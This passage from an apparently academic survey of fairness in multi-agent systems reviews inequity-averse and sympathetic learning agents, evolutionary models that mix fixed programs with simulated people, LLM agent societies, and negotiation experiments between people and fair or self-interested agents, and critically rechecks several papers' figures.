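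The theory permits any agreement that gives both players at least 27.3, but the formula may explain why the automata ended up close to equality. While points remain unclaimed, one more point is worth 1.6 units of utility to the agent that is behind and only 0.7 to the agent that is ahead. The agent that is behind therefore has a stronger incentive to raise its demand.

The table shows the larger ultimatum games, where agents take portions in turn.

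| Agents | Least the last agent accepts | Last agent's average | Average of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 18.0 | 41.0 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.7 | about 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.2 | about 1 |

With three agents, the first could have taken more than 60 points without provoking a refusal. It got only 41 because the first two agents raised their demands together until they reached the last agent's limit. With a hundred agents, the last one did better than the rest because the others could only approximate the best demand. The original learning rate was too high for this many agents, and 19% of runs failed to maintain a valid division. A rate one tenth as high fixed this. In the bargaining game, a hundred agents got roughly a point each.

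All these runs began from a division that every agent would accept, usually an equal one. Some runs with groups of up to ten began from random divisions that nobody would refuse, and the results hardly changed. If an agent rejects the starting division, the automata either stay there or, with the repaired rule, learn to demand nothing. The designer therefore has to find an acceptable agreement before the agents can improve on it.

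De Jong and colleagues conclude that their agents play in a "human" way. They tested whether the agents reach the outcome that the formula predicts when the responder follows the same formula with a known weight. The automaton's offer is well below the average human offer. No person played against the agents, so the experiment cannot show how many people would accept that offer.

### Agents that start out selfish

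Because a designer can't expect everyone else's agents to adopt the same formula, de Jong and Tuyls (2010), in *Human-inspired computational fairness*, added fines and let agents choose their partners. Their agents play a public goods game in pairs with neighbours in a network. Each contributes up to 10 points, and the pair shares 1.5 times the total. One third of the agents always contribute 10. The rest adjust their contributions as they learn, half of them starting at zero and half at around 7.

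An agent that contributed more than its neighbour may fine the neighbour 3 points. The probability of a fine is one tenth of the difference in contributions, so an agent that gave 5 fines a neighbour that gave 3 with a probability of 20%. Because the probability depends on the difference, a smaller contributor gains slightly by giving more, even if it cares only about its own points. It loses 0.25 points for each extra point it contributes, but its expected fine falls by 0.3. If an agent that gave 8 instead fined every smaller contributor, a neighbour that moved from 2 to 3 would receive the same fine as before and lose another 0.25 points on its contribution.

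Average contributions rose to around 9 in populations of 50 to 500 agents, and about 75% of neighbouring pairs settled on similar contributions. When agents could also drop a neighbour that gave less and link to one of that neighbour's neighbours, nearly all pairs settled on similar contributions. Without any unconditional contributors, the learners settled at about 7, the most generous level present at the start.

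These results are weaker evidence about uncooperative agents than they seem, because the selfish learners differed from the cooperative ones only in their initial contribution. All of them responded to fines, and none was a committed free rider or saved money by refusing to punish others. De Jong and Tuyls acknowledge that they can do little about an agent that changes its utility function to cheat.

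### One sympathetic agent in a stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether a designer who controls only one agent can gain by making it sympathetic. In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt or forage. In their basic version, hunting together gives each player a reward of 2, and foraging gives 1 whatever the other does. A lone hunter does worse than a forager. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts, but each player may doubt that the other will hunt.

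Suppose a lone hunter loses 2 points. A self-interested agent hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least 0.75. A sympathetic agent, which weighs both payoffs equally, has a threshold of 0.375 because it also counts the loss its partner would suffer by hunting alone. Its partner therefore meets a hunter more often and, because it is learning too, becomes more likely to hunt. If both end up hunting, the sympathetic agent's principal earns 2 points instead of 1, even though the partner never saw the agent's preferences.

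Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that more sympathy in either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. They also prove that enough sympathy in one player makes joint hunting the only stable result from any intermediate starting beliefs. In the game they simulated, however, that player would have to care only about its partner's reward, because an agent with any self-interest still prefers to forage if it is sure that its partner will. Their simulated sympathetic agents weighted both players' rewards equally, which made joint hunting more likely but did not guarantee it. One sympathetic agent was almost as effective as two in these simulations.

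In groups of five, one sympathetic agent made joint hunting much more likely when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, where the other agents played only with it. It had little influence when all the agents played with each other. In a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort any agent made, even groups of five sympathetic agents coordinated poorly.

The next experiments used deep reinforcement learning, in which the learner is a neural network. The agents moved around small grids and received the board as pixels. In one game, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 to both agents. Making one agent sympathetic helped in this game, because random movement often led to mature plants and the partner soon learned the benefit of waiting. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent. Making one agent sympathetic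 achieved little there, because an untrained agent usually met the stag alone and learned to stay away.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that selfish play is better against a partner that doesn't adapt enough, and that a partner may exploit a sympathetic agent in a social dilemma. Their result therefore supports choosing a sympathetic agent for a principal who wants only points, but only in coordination problems where the partner is still learning.

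### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied games in which agents are tempted to defect. Five agents move around a grid, see a small area around themselves, and earn a point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, waste builds up in the water supply and stops apples growing unless some agents leave the orchard to remove it. In Harvest, an apple has a 5% chance per step of growing back if at least three others are nearby, 0.5% if there is one and zero if there are none, so greedy agents can strip an area for good. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

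The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares payoffs at a single moment, but these agents collect apples at different times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade:

e(now) = f · e(one step ago) + r(now)

Here r is the reward an agent has just received and f is a fraction below 1. If f is 0.9, an apple still counts for about 0.35 ten steps later. At every step, the envy and guilt penalties apply to the gaps between these totals, and the agent receives its latest reward minus both penalties. The best weights were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. These weights aren't comparable with the human averages, because the agent incurs the penalties repeatedly during a game.

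Guilt led agents to cooperate in Cleanup, where self-interested agents failed to. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly removed large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. A guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this creates apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because fining another agent doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

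In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more, even when just one agent in five was envious, because that agent fined the ones that took too much. But each fine took a combined 51 points, equal to 51 apples, from the agent that imposed it and the agent it punished, and the group lost a huge part of its gains to fines.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties, and the benefits disappeared. They infer that the penalties act as an early warning. Overharvesting damages everyone later, but an agent has trouble connecting that loss with actions it took hundreds of steps earlier. An immediate penalty is easier to learn from. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the agents learning their own long-term interests better, and not from a change in what they value.

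Simple versions of the dictator game show the preferences more directly. In these games, two agents occupied separate rooms. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent their remaining apples to the other room. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Self-interested agents pressed neither button.

The dilemma between owners also arises in Cleanup, where each owner would gain by sending a selfish agent into a group of guilty ones. Guilt worked there only when a large proportion of the agents were guilty, and the authors describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

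### Target angles as a training reward

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, by McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, uses the target-angle version of social value orientation as a training reward:

U = r − w · |target angle − observed angle|

observed angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is again calculated from rewards smoothed over time, and w sets the strength of the penalty. McKee and colleagues set w to 0.1 for Cleanup and 0.2 for HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest with apples in separate patches. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows total points and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one earns everything.

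| Target angles | HarvestPatch points | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup points | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied around 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Agents with a 45° target want equal rewards, but in Cleanup they earned almost nothing. When nobody has any apples, rewards are already equal, so these agents have little reason to start cleaning. At 90°, every agent wants the rewards to go to others. Most of them did the work while a few collected most of the apples, which explains the high total and low equality in HarvestPatch.

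McKee and colleagues conclude that varied populations avoid this split, and report that they had higher median earnings in both games. Their comparison doesn't isolate variety, however, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. They did train both varied and uniform populations at 45°, and there variety made little difference. In HarvestPatch, the gap of 98 points was well below the standard deviation of 236 among the varied populations. The high average target may explain the success at 75° just as well as variety does.

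An agent with a fixed target also can't react to how others have treated it. In *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2023) let agents in a trading game depart from their usual orientation after good or bad results. An agent became more likely to choose the action that minimised inequality after a success, and the one that maximised it after a failure. Inequality between agents with different orientations fell significantly, while total welfare fell slightly. These agents followed prewritten rules, so the experiment doesn't show that such behaviour would emerge through learning.

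### What later tests found

Researchers still use inequity aversion and target angles as baselines for new methods, often in versions of the same two games. These baselines don't always do well. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a four-agent version of Cleanup. The paper attributes this to the agents' heavy reliance on individual rewards, since cleaning earns an agent no direct reward. Agents that received the group's total reward did learn, but one of them monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned.

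Wei and colleagues had more success with inequity aversion in a two-agent version. It reduced inequality, but mainly because the free rider left some apples for the other agent, not because the pair cleaned more. Agents trained with Wei and colleagues' own combination of sympathy and equality learned more slowly but collected significantly more in the end. Neither experiment exactly replicates the five-agent study by Hughes and colleagues, and both teams were testing inequity aversion as a rival to their own method.

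A more basic objection is that rewards based on envy and guilt can encourage defection when agents' circumstances differ. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the one with the conviction serves 6 years and the other serves 1. If only the one with the conviction defects, he serves 5 years and the other serves 3. Defecting saves him a year and narrows the gap from 5 years to 2, so envy gives him a further reason to defect. He serves longer than the other prisoner in every outcome, so guilt never counts against defecting. Without the extra five years, defecting alone would put him ahead, and guilt would count against it.

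Demir and colleagues propose to measure each agent's running total against the lowest and highest totals it has had so far, so that two agents halfway up their own ranges count as equally well off. They also give more weight to social preferences in agents that have more influence on the environment, and they replace information about everyone's rewards with local feedback. They report that cooperation emerges faster than with existing methods when agents differ. But rescaling also builds in a moral judgement, because an agent that can never earn much no longer counts as worse off, even if its principal would complain about that limit.

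Another option is to compare what agents contribute instead of what they earn. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes agents that dislike having a worse reputation than their peers and, to a lesser degree, dislike others free-riding on their efforts. The agents need a public record of contributions but don't need to know each other's payoffs.

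Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe the others' running reward totals, which competing owners would have little reason to reveal. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tests agents that don't observe others' rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that could see only part of the map earned nothing without memory and collected only about 400 apples with it. The paper attributes this failure to each agent using its own experience to value what another agent will see next. Because the other agent sees a different part of the map, the first agent misjudges the other's prospects and reacts to inequality that isn't there.

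Other learners in the same tests did far better. The most productive learner with memory collected 2,196 apples but left its poorest agent with none. Another collected 1,725 and had the highest Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' payoffs and so is zero if any agent gets nothing.

The settings chosen can matter as much as the formula. In the same tests, an ordinary self-interested learner with memory collected only three apples in Cleanup, which the paper presents as a warning about choosing settings from just two trial runs.

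## Simulations of societies that mix fair and self-interested agents

Designers usually can't choose which other agents theirs will meet. In a mixed society, an agent's earnings depend on how common each type is, whether agents can leave bad partners, and whether people copy whoever does well. Most of the simulations below give each type fixed preferences or a fixed strategy instead of letting it learn from scratch, which makes it easier to see why one type earns more than another.

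### Sympathy, parity and reciprocity on a network

Nanda Kumar, Crawford and Sen (2018), in *Effects of Parity, Sympathy and Reciprocity in Increasing Social Welfare*, put 100 agents on a network and had neighbours play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first. Two cooperators earn 5 points each and two defectors earn nothing. A lone defector earns 5.1 and leaves the cooperator with −0.1, so defecting on a cooperator gains 0.1 points and costs the partner 5.1. Each agent has the utility

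U = a · x + b · y − c · |x − y| + d · R

The four weights add up to 1 and represent self-interest, sympathy, parity and reciprocity. Parity is inequity aversion that weighs being ahead and being behind equally. The reciprocity term, R, adds the partner's payoff if the partner cooperated and subtracts it if the partner defected. Sympathetic, parity and reciprocal agents put half their weight on their own payoff and half on the motive they are named for, while mixed agents weight all four equally. The simulations include strict reciprocators, which subtract a defector's full payoff, and considerate ones, which subtract only part of it (half, in the example below).

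The table shows the utilities calculated from these weights. They differ from the paper's figures, which, for the sympathetic agent, count only the partner's payoff and, for parity and reciprocity, are twice as large as they should be. The last two columns give the expected utility of each opening move if the agent thinks a new partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| Agent | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Opens with cooperation | Opens with defection |
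|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 5 | −0.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| Sympathetic | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Parity | 2.5 | −2.65 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.075 | −0.025 |
| Strict reciprocal | 5 | −2.6 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Considerate reciprocal | 5 | −1.325 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| Mixed (strict) | 3.75 | −1.325 | −0.075 | 0 | 1.21 | −0.04 |

When they move second, all the agents except the self-interested one answer cooperation with cooperation. Only the sympathetic agent also cooperates after a defection.

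When a parity agent moves first, it assumes a 50% chance that its partner will cooperate. It defects because it values defecting at −0.025 and cooperating at −0.075. A second parity agent answers with defection, both record what happened, and neither ever has a reason to try cooperating. Strict reciprocators get stuck in the same way and by the same margin of 0.05. If either type had assumed a 51% chance of cooperation, it would have cooperated, and pairs of such agents would have earned 5 points each per encounter instead of nothing.

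The self-interested agents are also short-sighted. A parity agent that moves second returns cooperation, so a self-interested agent could earn 5 points by cooperating first. It doesn't account for this, because it predicts its partner's move from past moves and ignores the effect of its own. Nanda Kumar and colleagues conclude that pure selfishness is self-defeating, but their evidence concerns agents that don't plan one move ahead.

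### Which type earns more

In head-to-head tests, 50 agents of one type shared a network with 50 of another. Self-interested agents beat sympathetic ones, which kept cooperating with them regardless. Sympathetic agents beat parity agents and strict reciprocators, because they cooperate with each other while the other two types earn nothing among themselves. Parity agents, strict reciprocators and self-interested agents all tied at zero against each other. The paper describes this pattern as cyclic, although no type beat the self-interested agents.

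Considerate reciprocators did best. They cooperate first, keep cooperating with partners that reciprocate, and stop cooperating with persistent defectors. The paper ranks them above sympathetic agents in these tests but elsewhere describes the two types as doing equally well. The rules imply equal results, since both types cooperate in every encounter.

The ranking changed in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players gain by choosing the same activity but each prefers a different one. Sympathetic agents beat considerate reciprocators but lost to strict reciprocators. When all four types shared a network, sympathetic agents came first and parity agents last. The type that wins the prisoner's dilemma may therefore be a poor choice for a coordination problem.

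The paper also gives two answers on whether mixing motives helps agents. According to the introduction, agents with several motives are not necessarily better off than agents with one, but according to the conclusion, they generally do more for their own and social welfare. The results fall somewhere between these claims. Mixed agents did almost as well as considerate reciprocators in the prisoner's dilemma and came second to sympathetic agents in the battle of the sexes. The table suggests that mixed agents do well because they strongly favor cooperation at the start but still answer defection with defection, much as considerate reciprocators do.

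### What partner choice does

After 100 rounds, agents could change partners. Each agent asked its best partner to recommend a new one and formed the link if the expected utility exceeded a connection cost. It also dropped its worst partner if that partner was worth no more than the cost. In the prisoner's dilemma with equal numbers of all four types, all agents tried to keep sympathetic partners. Self-interested agents ended with the fewest links, but they earned more than parity agents and strict reciprocators because they gained more from each sympathetic partner. When the reciprocators were considerate instead of strict, they earned the most.

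Partner choice protects an agent only if it is willing to leave partners who exploit it. Under the stated weights, a sympathetic agent gets a utility of 2.5 from cooperating with someone who always defects, although it loses 0.1 points each time. It keeps this partner at a connection cost of 1, but at 3.5 it leaves and keeps only its cooperative partners, who each give it a utility of 5. A higher connection cost reduces the number of connections but can also remove exploiters from the network.

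The misprinted utilities don't change any agent's moves, but they give a sympathetic agent 5.1 for being exploited, which is more than it gets from mutual cooperation. With these values, it would prefer self-interested partners and keep them at every connection cost that Nanda Kumar and colleagues illustrate. The paper doesn't make clear which values the program used, so its results on networks are less reliable than its results on pairs.

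### Agents modelled on human giving

*Simulating Human Behaviors in Agent Societies* (Ruvinsky and Huhns, 2008) describes an earlier simulation that used experimental data instead of formulas. The data came from the sociologists Simpson and Willer, who had classed people as altruists or egoists and had them play a dictator game in private or in public. Altruists gave away 40% on average in private and 51% in public, and egoists gave 22% and 46%. Four types of human-like agent drew their gifts from distributions with roughly these averages. They played against three "rational" types: a philanthropist that always gives half, a selfish agent that gives nothing, and a reciprocator that keeps track of what it owes.

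Each pair took turns dividing 8 units. The selfish agents pulled ahead of the human-like ones by between 4 and 8 units per round. Most human-like agents pulled ahead of the philanthropist, and none fell far behind the reciprocator. Much of this follows from the rules of the dictator game, in which whoever gives less ends up with more. The result is weak evidence of what people would do, because the human-like agents don't take into account that their partner gives nothing.

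The human-like agents did well in a second game, where a player with 9 units learns how generous the other player was towards someone else and decides how much to pass on. Simpson and Willer's subjects had given in proportion to that generosity, with altruists matching all of a private gift and egoists matching 64% of a public one. A selfish agent therefore received nothing from any human-like agent and gained no advantage. It still took about 8 units per round from the philanthropist, which gave half to every player.

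The egoist acting in public did better than any other human-like type. It displayed a generous gift and then returned a smaller share than its partners had shown. But the simulation made this easy, because the first gift was hypothetical and the giver gave up nothing. If agents had to give up a lot to earn a reputation, the egoist might do much worse.

### A group ultimatum game

*Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents* (Paiva, Santos and Santos, 2018) proposed that a small minority of carefully designed agents might tip a society of people and machines towards cooperation. *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of this idea using an ultimatum game for groups. In the game, one proposer offers the other members a share of the pot. If enough of them accept, they divide the offer equally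 and the proposer keeps the rest. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

They first recruited 400 people online, 100 for each combination of group size and decision rule. Each participant stated an offer and the lowest offer they would accept, and earned a bonus that depended on the results of these choices in a randomly assembled group.

| Group size | Acceptances needed | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable offer |
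|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 4 | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 1 of 9 | 26.5% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 35.4% | 23.4% |

People offered significantly more when every responder had to agree. They also demanded more, though the difference was significant only in groups of five. Santos and colleagues describe this as people becoming fairer, but a self-interested proposer would also offer more when a single refusal can block the deal. The offers were also far from equal. An equal division among ten people would give the nine responders 90% of the pot, while an offer of 35.4% gives each responder about 4% and leaves the proposer almost 65%.

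No programs took part in this experiment. They appear only in the evolutionary model that Santos and colleagues built next, in which the people are simulated as well. The model has 100 players in groups of ten. A prosocial player offers 60% and refuses less, an asocial player offers 10% and accepts it, and a generous player offers 60% but accepts 10%. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with that of a randomly chosen other player and copies that player's strategy with the probability

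P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The number β is the strength of selection. When β is zero, payoffs don't matter, and a player comparing itself with another is equally likely to copy it or not. When β is large, players almost always copy those who earn more. Players also switch strategy at random 2% of the time.

When few acceptances were needed, almost everyone became asocial. Prosocial and generous players became much more common when eight or nine of the nine responders had to accept, which matches the direction of the experiment's results. Santos and colleagues then required five acceptances, a rule under which asocial players normally prevail, and added programs that always play the prosocial strategy. When these programs made up 10% of the population, more than 80% of the population, including the programs, was prosocial in the long run.

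### How much of this is copying?

Santos and colleagues attribute the effect to there being more prosocial players to imitate and to asocial proposers meeting more refusals. Their equations suggest that imitation accounts for most of it. Ten players share a pot worth 1, so payoffs rarely differ by more than about 0.05. With β = 1, the value used for their main results, the probability of copying stays within two percentage points of 50%. Setting β to zero removes payoffs from the equations, and ten fixed agents among 100 players still bring the average prosocial share to about 77%.

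The fixed agents are influential because others copy them and they never copy anyone. In that version of the model, ten programs that always played the asocial strategy would make 77% of the population asocial. Paiva and colleagues had anticipated this kind of competition between prosocial agents and agents designed to benefit a few.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when payoffs count for more. In the model, 100 simulated people only propose and another 100 only respond. Proposers offer 50% or 10%, and responders are either strict, refusing 10%, or lenient, accepting it. Fixed programs join one side or the other, and people copy members of their own side, including the programs.

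At β = 0.1, one strict program among the responders was enough to make both sides fair in the long run. One program that always made fair offers made the proposers fair, but only some of the responders. At β = 100, about 58 strict responders were needed, and no number of fair proposers was enough on its own. Strict responders make low offers less profitable, while fair proposers pay strict and lenient people alike and so give lenient people no reason to become strict.

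However, the threshold of 58 looks low. If 58 of the 158 responders are strict programs and the other 100 are lenient people, a proposer who offers 10% still averages 0.57, compared with 0.50 for a fair offer. The 10% offer earns less than the fair one only when there are more than 80 programs. At β = 100, people nearly always choose the option with the higher payoff, so it isn't obvious why fewer programs should be enough to shift a population that starts out unfair.

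Song and colleagues then tried a program that predicts each responder's limit and offers 50% only to strict responders. About 8 of these agents were enough at β = 100, because strict people now earned visibly more than lenient ones. They call this agent discriminatory and present it as a way to promote fairness, but a purely self-interested proposer that knew everyone's limit would make the same offers. Society gains because people learn to refuse low offers, and until they do, the program makes its lowest offers to the people with the lowest limits.

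Discriminatory proposers also need perfect information about each responder, and their success depends more on the payoffs than that of fixed fair agents. In the settings Song and colleagues tried, fairness became nearly universal in about half of the cases with discriminatory proposers and in 88% of those with fixed fair agents, though the 88% comes from tests that could include up to 100 programs on each side. A more generous fair offer helped the discriminatory agents but hindered the fixed ones.

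The strength of selection made a similar difference in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023), programs that helped everyone led to more cooperation when selection was weak, while programs that helped only cooperators led to more when it was strong. A designer choosing between these agents therefore needs to know how closely real people track each other's earnings, which none of these models measures.

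### When people are fair only to machines

Fixed agents can also have effects that nobody intended. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, modelled 100 simulated people who play two-person ultimatum games with each other and, in 10% of encounters, with programs. A program estimates each person's lowest acceptable offer and proposes exactly that, which rewards people for demanding more. When it responds, it accepts an offer p with the probability

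f(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ · (c − p)))

Here c is the offer it accepts half the time, set at 25%, and θ controls how sharply acceptance rises around that point. People again copy those who earn more, but new strategies arise only in small steps.

The population can end up in three states. In the first, the programs succeed and people settle on the same fairer offer and demand. In the second, the programs fail and people offer and demand nothing. In the third, people make offers that suit the programs but demand more than other people offer. At θ = 10, the equations give an offer of about 41% and a demand of 50%, the maximum the model allows. People then trade with programs but refuse every offer from each other, so nine out of ten encounters earn nothing.

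Everyone stays in this third state because no small change helps them. If one person demands slightly less, other people's offers are still too low, and the programs pay that person less than before. Lowering the demand from 50% to 41% would lead to deals with everyone, but the model doesn't let people change by that much at once. Real people can, so this state may be less stable in practice than in the model.

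The intended state is also hard to reach. With programs in 10% of encounters, it exists only if θ is above roughly 50, at which a program accepts an offer of 20% about 7% of the time and an offer of 30% about 93% of the time. Even then, people settle at offers of around 26%, because the programs don't require more. A steep rule also gives thoroughly selfish people no reason to start offering more, since an offer of 1% is as sure to fail as an offer of zero. By the paper's formula, programs would have to make up almost all encounters to shift a population that offers nothing, compared with about 62% at θ = 10.

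Cimpeanu and Stewart found that raising c to 50% removes the third state. People then end up either splitting equally or acting completely selfishly, depending largely on where they started. In this model, a program that requires only modest fairness is riskier than one that requires an equal split.

They also asked whether a program should reveal that it is a program. The answer depends on how people react and on whether openness helps the program estimate their limits. If people respond to a known program by offering more and demanding more, and the program learns more about them, openness is always beneficial. In a repeated game of exchanging favours, however, openness usually made suitable strategies harder to find.

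### Societies of language-model agents

Recent simulations use strategies written by language models. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to write either selfish or collective strategies for social dilemmas and then turn them into code. Each model produced 512 strategies of each type for each game. The agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

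A simulated population of 512 users then chose among combinations of model and instruction, copying users who earned more. In larger groups, selfish instructions became dominant and welfare fell. Group size matters in the public goods game because a player's return on a contribution shrinks as the group grows. With a multiplier of 2, a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Reciprocity also works poorly in a large anonymous group, because an agent can't withhold cooperation from a defector without withholding it from everyone else.

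This population had no fixed agents to keep it stable, and the tendency to copy success worked against cooperation. This is the same dilemma between owners as before. Willis and colleagues say their analysis shows which mixtures a population tends toward, but not how quickly real users would get there.

Other language-model societies give less uniform results. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents that started with altruistic or selfish beliefs harvested a shared resource. Altruistic populations generally lasted longer in harsh environments. In rich environments, populations of smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, because altruists sometimes harvested too little and starved. Mixed populations did best with rule-based agents, which copied successful strategies, but had no consistent advantage with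 language models, because the models stuck to their initial beliefs.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) also examines partner choice, in a simulated society of agents that care about everyone, about those who reciprocate, about their family, or only about themselves. The agents that cared about everyone invited all types to work with them. The rest preferred reciprocal and universally caring partners to family-minded and selfish ones. Unlike the sympathetic agents on the 2018 network, these agents had no fixed formula for valuing a partner. However, a language model told to play a selfish character may be drawing on stories about selfish people.

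The models of people and programs all assume that people respond to a program's behaviour in some regular way, usually by copying it when it earns more. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that even a small share of simple, fixed agents can change how people behave, and calls for closer links between such models and behavioural experiments. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) provides early support for treating human and AI partners alike. People made similar choices in a prisoner's dilemma whether their partner was labelled a human or an AI, and in both cases nearly half expected cooperation and cooperated themselves. The study didn't test whether people would copy a program's strategy.

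## Experiments in which people face fair or self-interested agents

The simulated people in the previous section mostly copied whoever earned more. Real people can also walk out of a negotiation, take advantage of a generous partner, or behave differently because they know the partner is a machine, so how much an agent gains by being fair depends on how they respond.

### Negotiating over books, hats and balls

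In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), Chawla, Wu and colleagues trained six agents to negotiate in written English and then had people bargain with them. In each negotiation, two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole collection, and both score zero if they fail to agree. Because their values differ, a good deal can give them a combined score above 10.

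An agent usually learns first to imitate human negotiators, and then improves by trial and error against a fixed copy of the imitator. Chawla and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way doesn't learn that people walk away. About 80% of the human dialogues end in agreement, so the imitator agrees to almost anything. In one example, it accepted a deal that gave it nothing and its opponent 8 points.

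Chawla and colleagues varied the agents' reward and practice partner. Self-interested agents maximised their own points, while fair agents used the Fehr–Schmidt formula with envy and guilt weights both set to 0.75. Each agent practised against one partner, either the imitator, a self-interested agent or a fair agent, and scored zero if a dialogue reached 20 messages. After practice, each agent negotiated with nearly 100 people.

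| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Talks that failed | Agent's points when talks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% | 6.43 |
| Fair | Self-interested | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% | 6.12 |
| Self-interested | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% | 6.96 |
| Self-interested | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% | 6.88 |
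| Self-interested | Self-interested | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% | 6.54 |

In this experiment, fair and self-interested agents did not differ significantly in the points they earned for their principals, but people earned more with fair agents, averaging 5.73 points compared with 5.16. Self-interested agents earned more from successful talks, averaging 6.79 points compared with 6.28 for fair agents, but more of their talks failed. The self-interested agent that practised against the imitator would have matched its fair counterpart if about 14% of its talks had failed instead of 20%.

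The exception is the self-interested agent that practised against another self-interested agent. Its practice partner rarely gave way, so holding out led to deadlock and a score of zero. Chawla and colleagues think this is why the agent learned to concede. People earned more with it than with any other agent.

In one negotiation, the person valued only the single book, and the agent mainly wanted the ball. The agent first asked for both the book and the ball, then settled for the ball and two of the three hats. It scored 7 and the person scored 10. By the fair agents' formula, this deal is worth only 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75 to the agent, less than a deal that gives each side 5. A strong dislike of inequality can therefore lead an agent to prefer a deal that is worse for both sides. This may be why successful talks produced slightly more total points with self-interested agents (12.8 to 13.4)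 than with fair agents (12.0 to 12.7).

### Why people rated one selfish agent almost as highly as the fair ones

After the talks, people rated their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked the agent. Fair agents scored significantly higher on both. Among the self-interested agents, the one that had practised against a self-interested partner scored best and came close to the fair agents.

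This is probably because people responded to what the agent did and couldn't see its objective. It reached a deal nine times out of ten and left them with plenty of points. But people earned at least as much from this agent as from the fair ones and didn't rate it any higher, so something else, perhaps how it bargained, may have lowered its ratings. The evidence that the practice partner affected satisfaction is also weak (p = 0.08).

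This result supports the argument that a self-interested agent will treat people fairly if it understands how they react, but the agent did so only after practising against the right partner. With a fair reward, talks failed about 5% of the time whichever partner the agent had practised against. With a selfish reward, they failed 10% to 24% of the time. A designer who doesn't know how well the practice partner resembles real customers may therefore find the fair reward safer. These agents were small neural networks, much simpler than current language models, so the exact rates probably don't carry over.

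### A trading game in which equal totals hid different conduct

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people with language models and a program written for the study's chip-trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, and games have two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar a chip. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, each blue chip the first trades to the second creates 70 cents of value for them to share.

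Each player gets three turns to offer chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two players accept or refuse, and if both accept, one of them, chosen at random, makes the trade. Players earn their surplus, the increase in the value of their chips.

Qian and colleagues had 216 people play 144 games, then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents (both language models from 2024) and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were purely self-interested. Each one considered every set of values the others might have, made the offer with the highest expected gain for itself, and ruled out values that didn't fit the others' replies.

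The table shows results for three colours. The first column of figures gives each group's surplus as a share of the highest total possible without making anyone worse off. The other two columns give averages for accepted offers.

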